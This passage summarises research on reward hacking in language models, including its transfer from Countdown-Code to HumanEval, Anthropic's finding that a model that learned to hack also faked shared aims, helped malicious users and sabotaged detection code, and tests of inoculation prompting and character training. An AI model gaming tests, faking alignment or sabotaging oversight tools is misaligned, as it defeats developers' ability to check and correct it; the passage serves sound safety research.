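Hacking learned on one task can carry over to others. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on Countdown-Code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 3% before training to 38% after. The form of hacking also changed. The models now wrote programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests without solving the general problem. A language model identified these hacks, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

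In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests could lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model information about reward hacking methods and trained it in programming environments that Anthropic had used for real models. Once it had learned to hack, the model also cooperated with malicious users in some tests and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

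The environments were real, but the researchers had deliberately taught the model about hacking, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, worked even though the model still learned to hack. A plausible explanation is that hacking with permission does not teach the model to act against its instructions.

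Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting. Their models hacked in nearly all responses while the prompt described the loophole, and almost stopped when the researchers removed the description. But Qwen2.5-7B's true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, so inoculation preserved useful ability less well than clean fine-tuning data or a direct penalty.

Training a model to have good values beforehand may not be enough to prevent hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) gave versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b "character training", which teaches a model to follow a set of rules or values, and then trained them in programming environments that rewarded hacking. Character training did not prevent hacking on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that passing required a hack.
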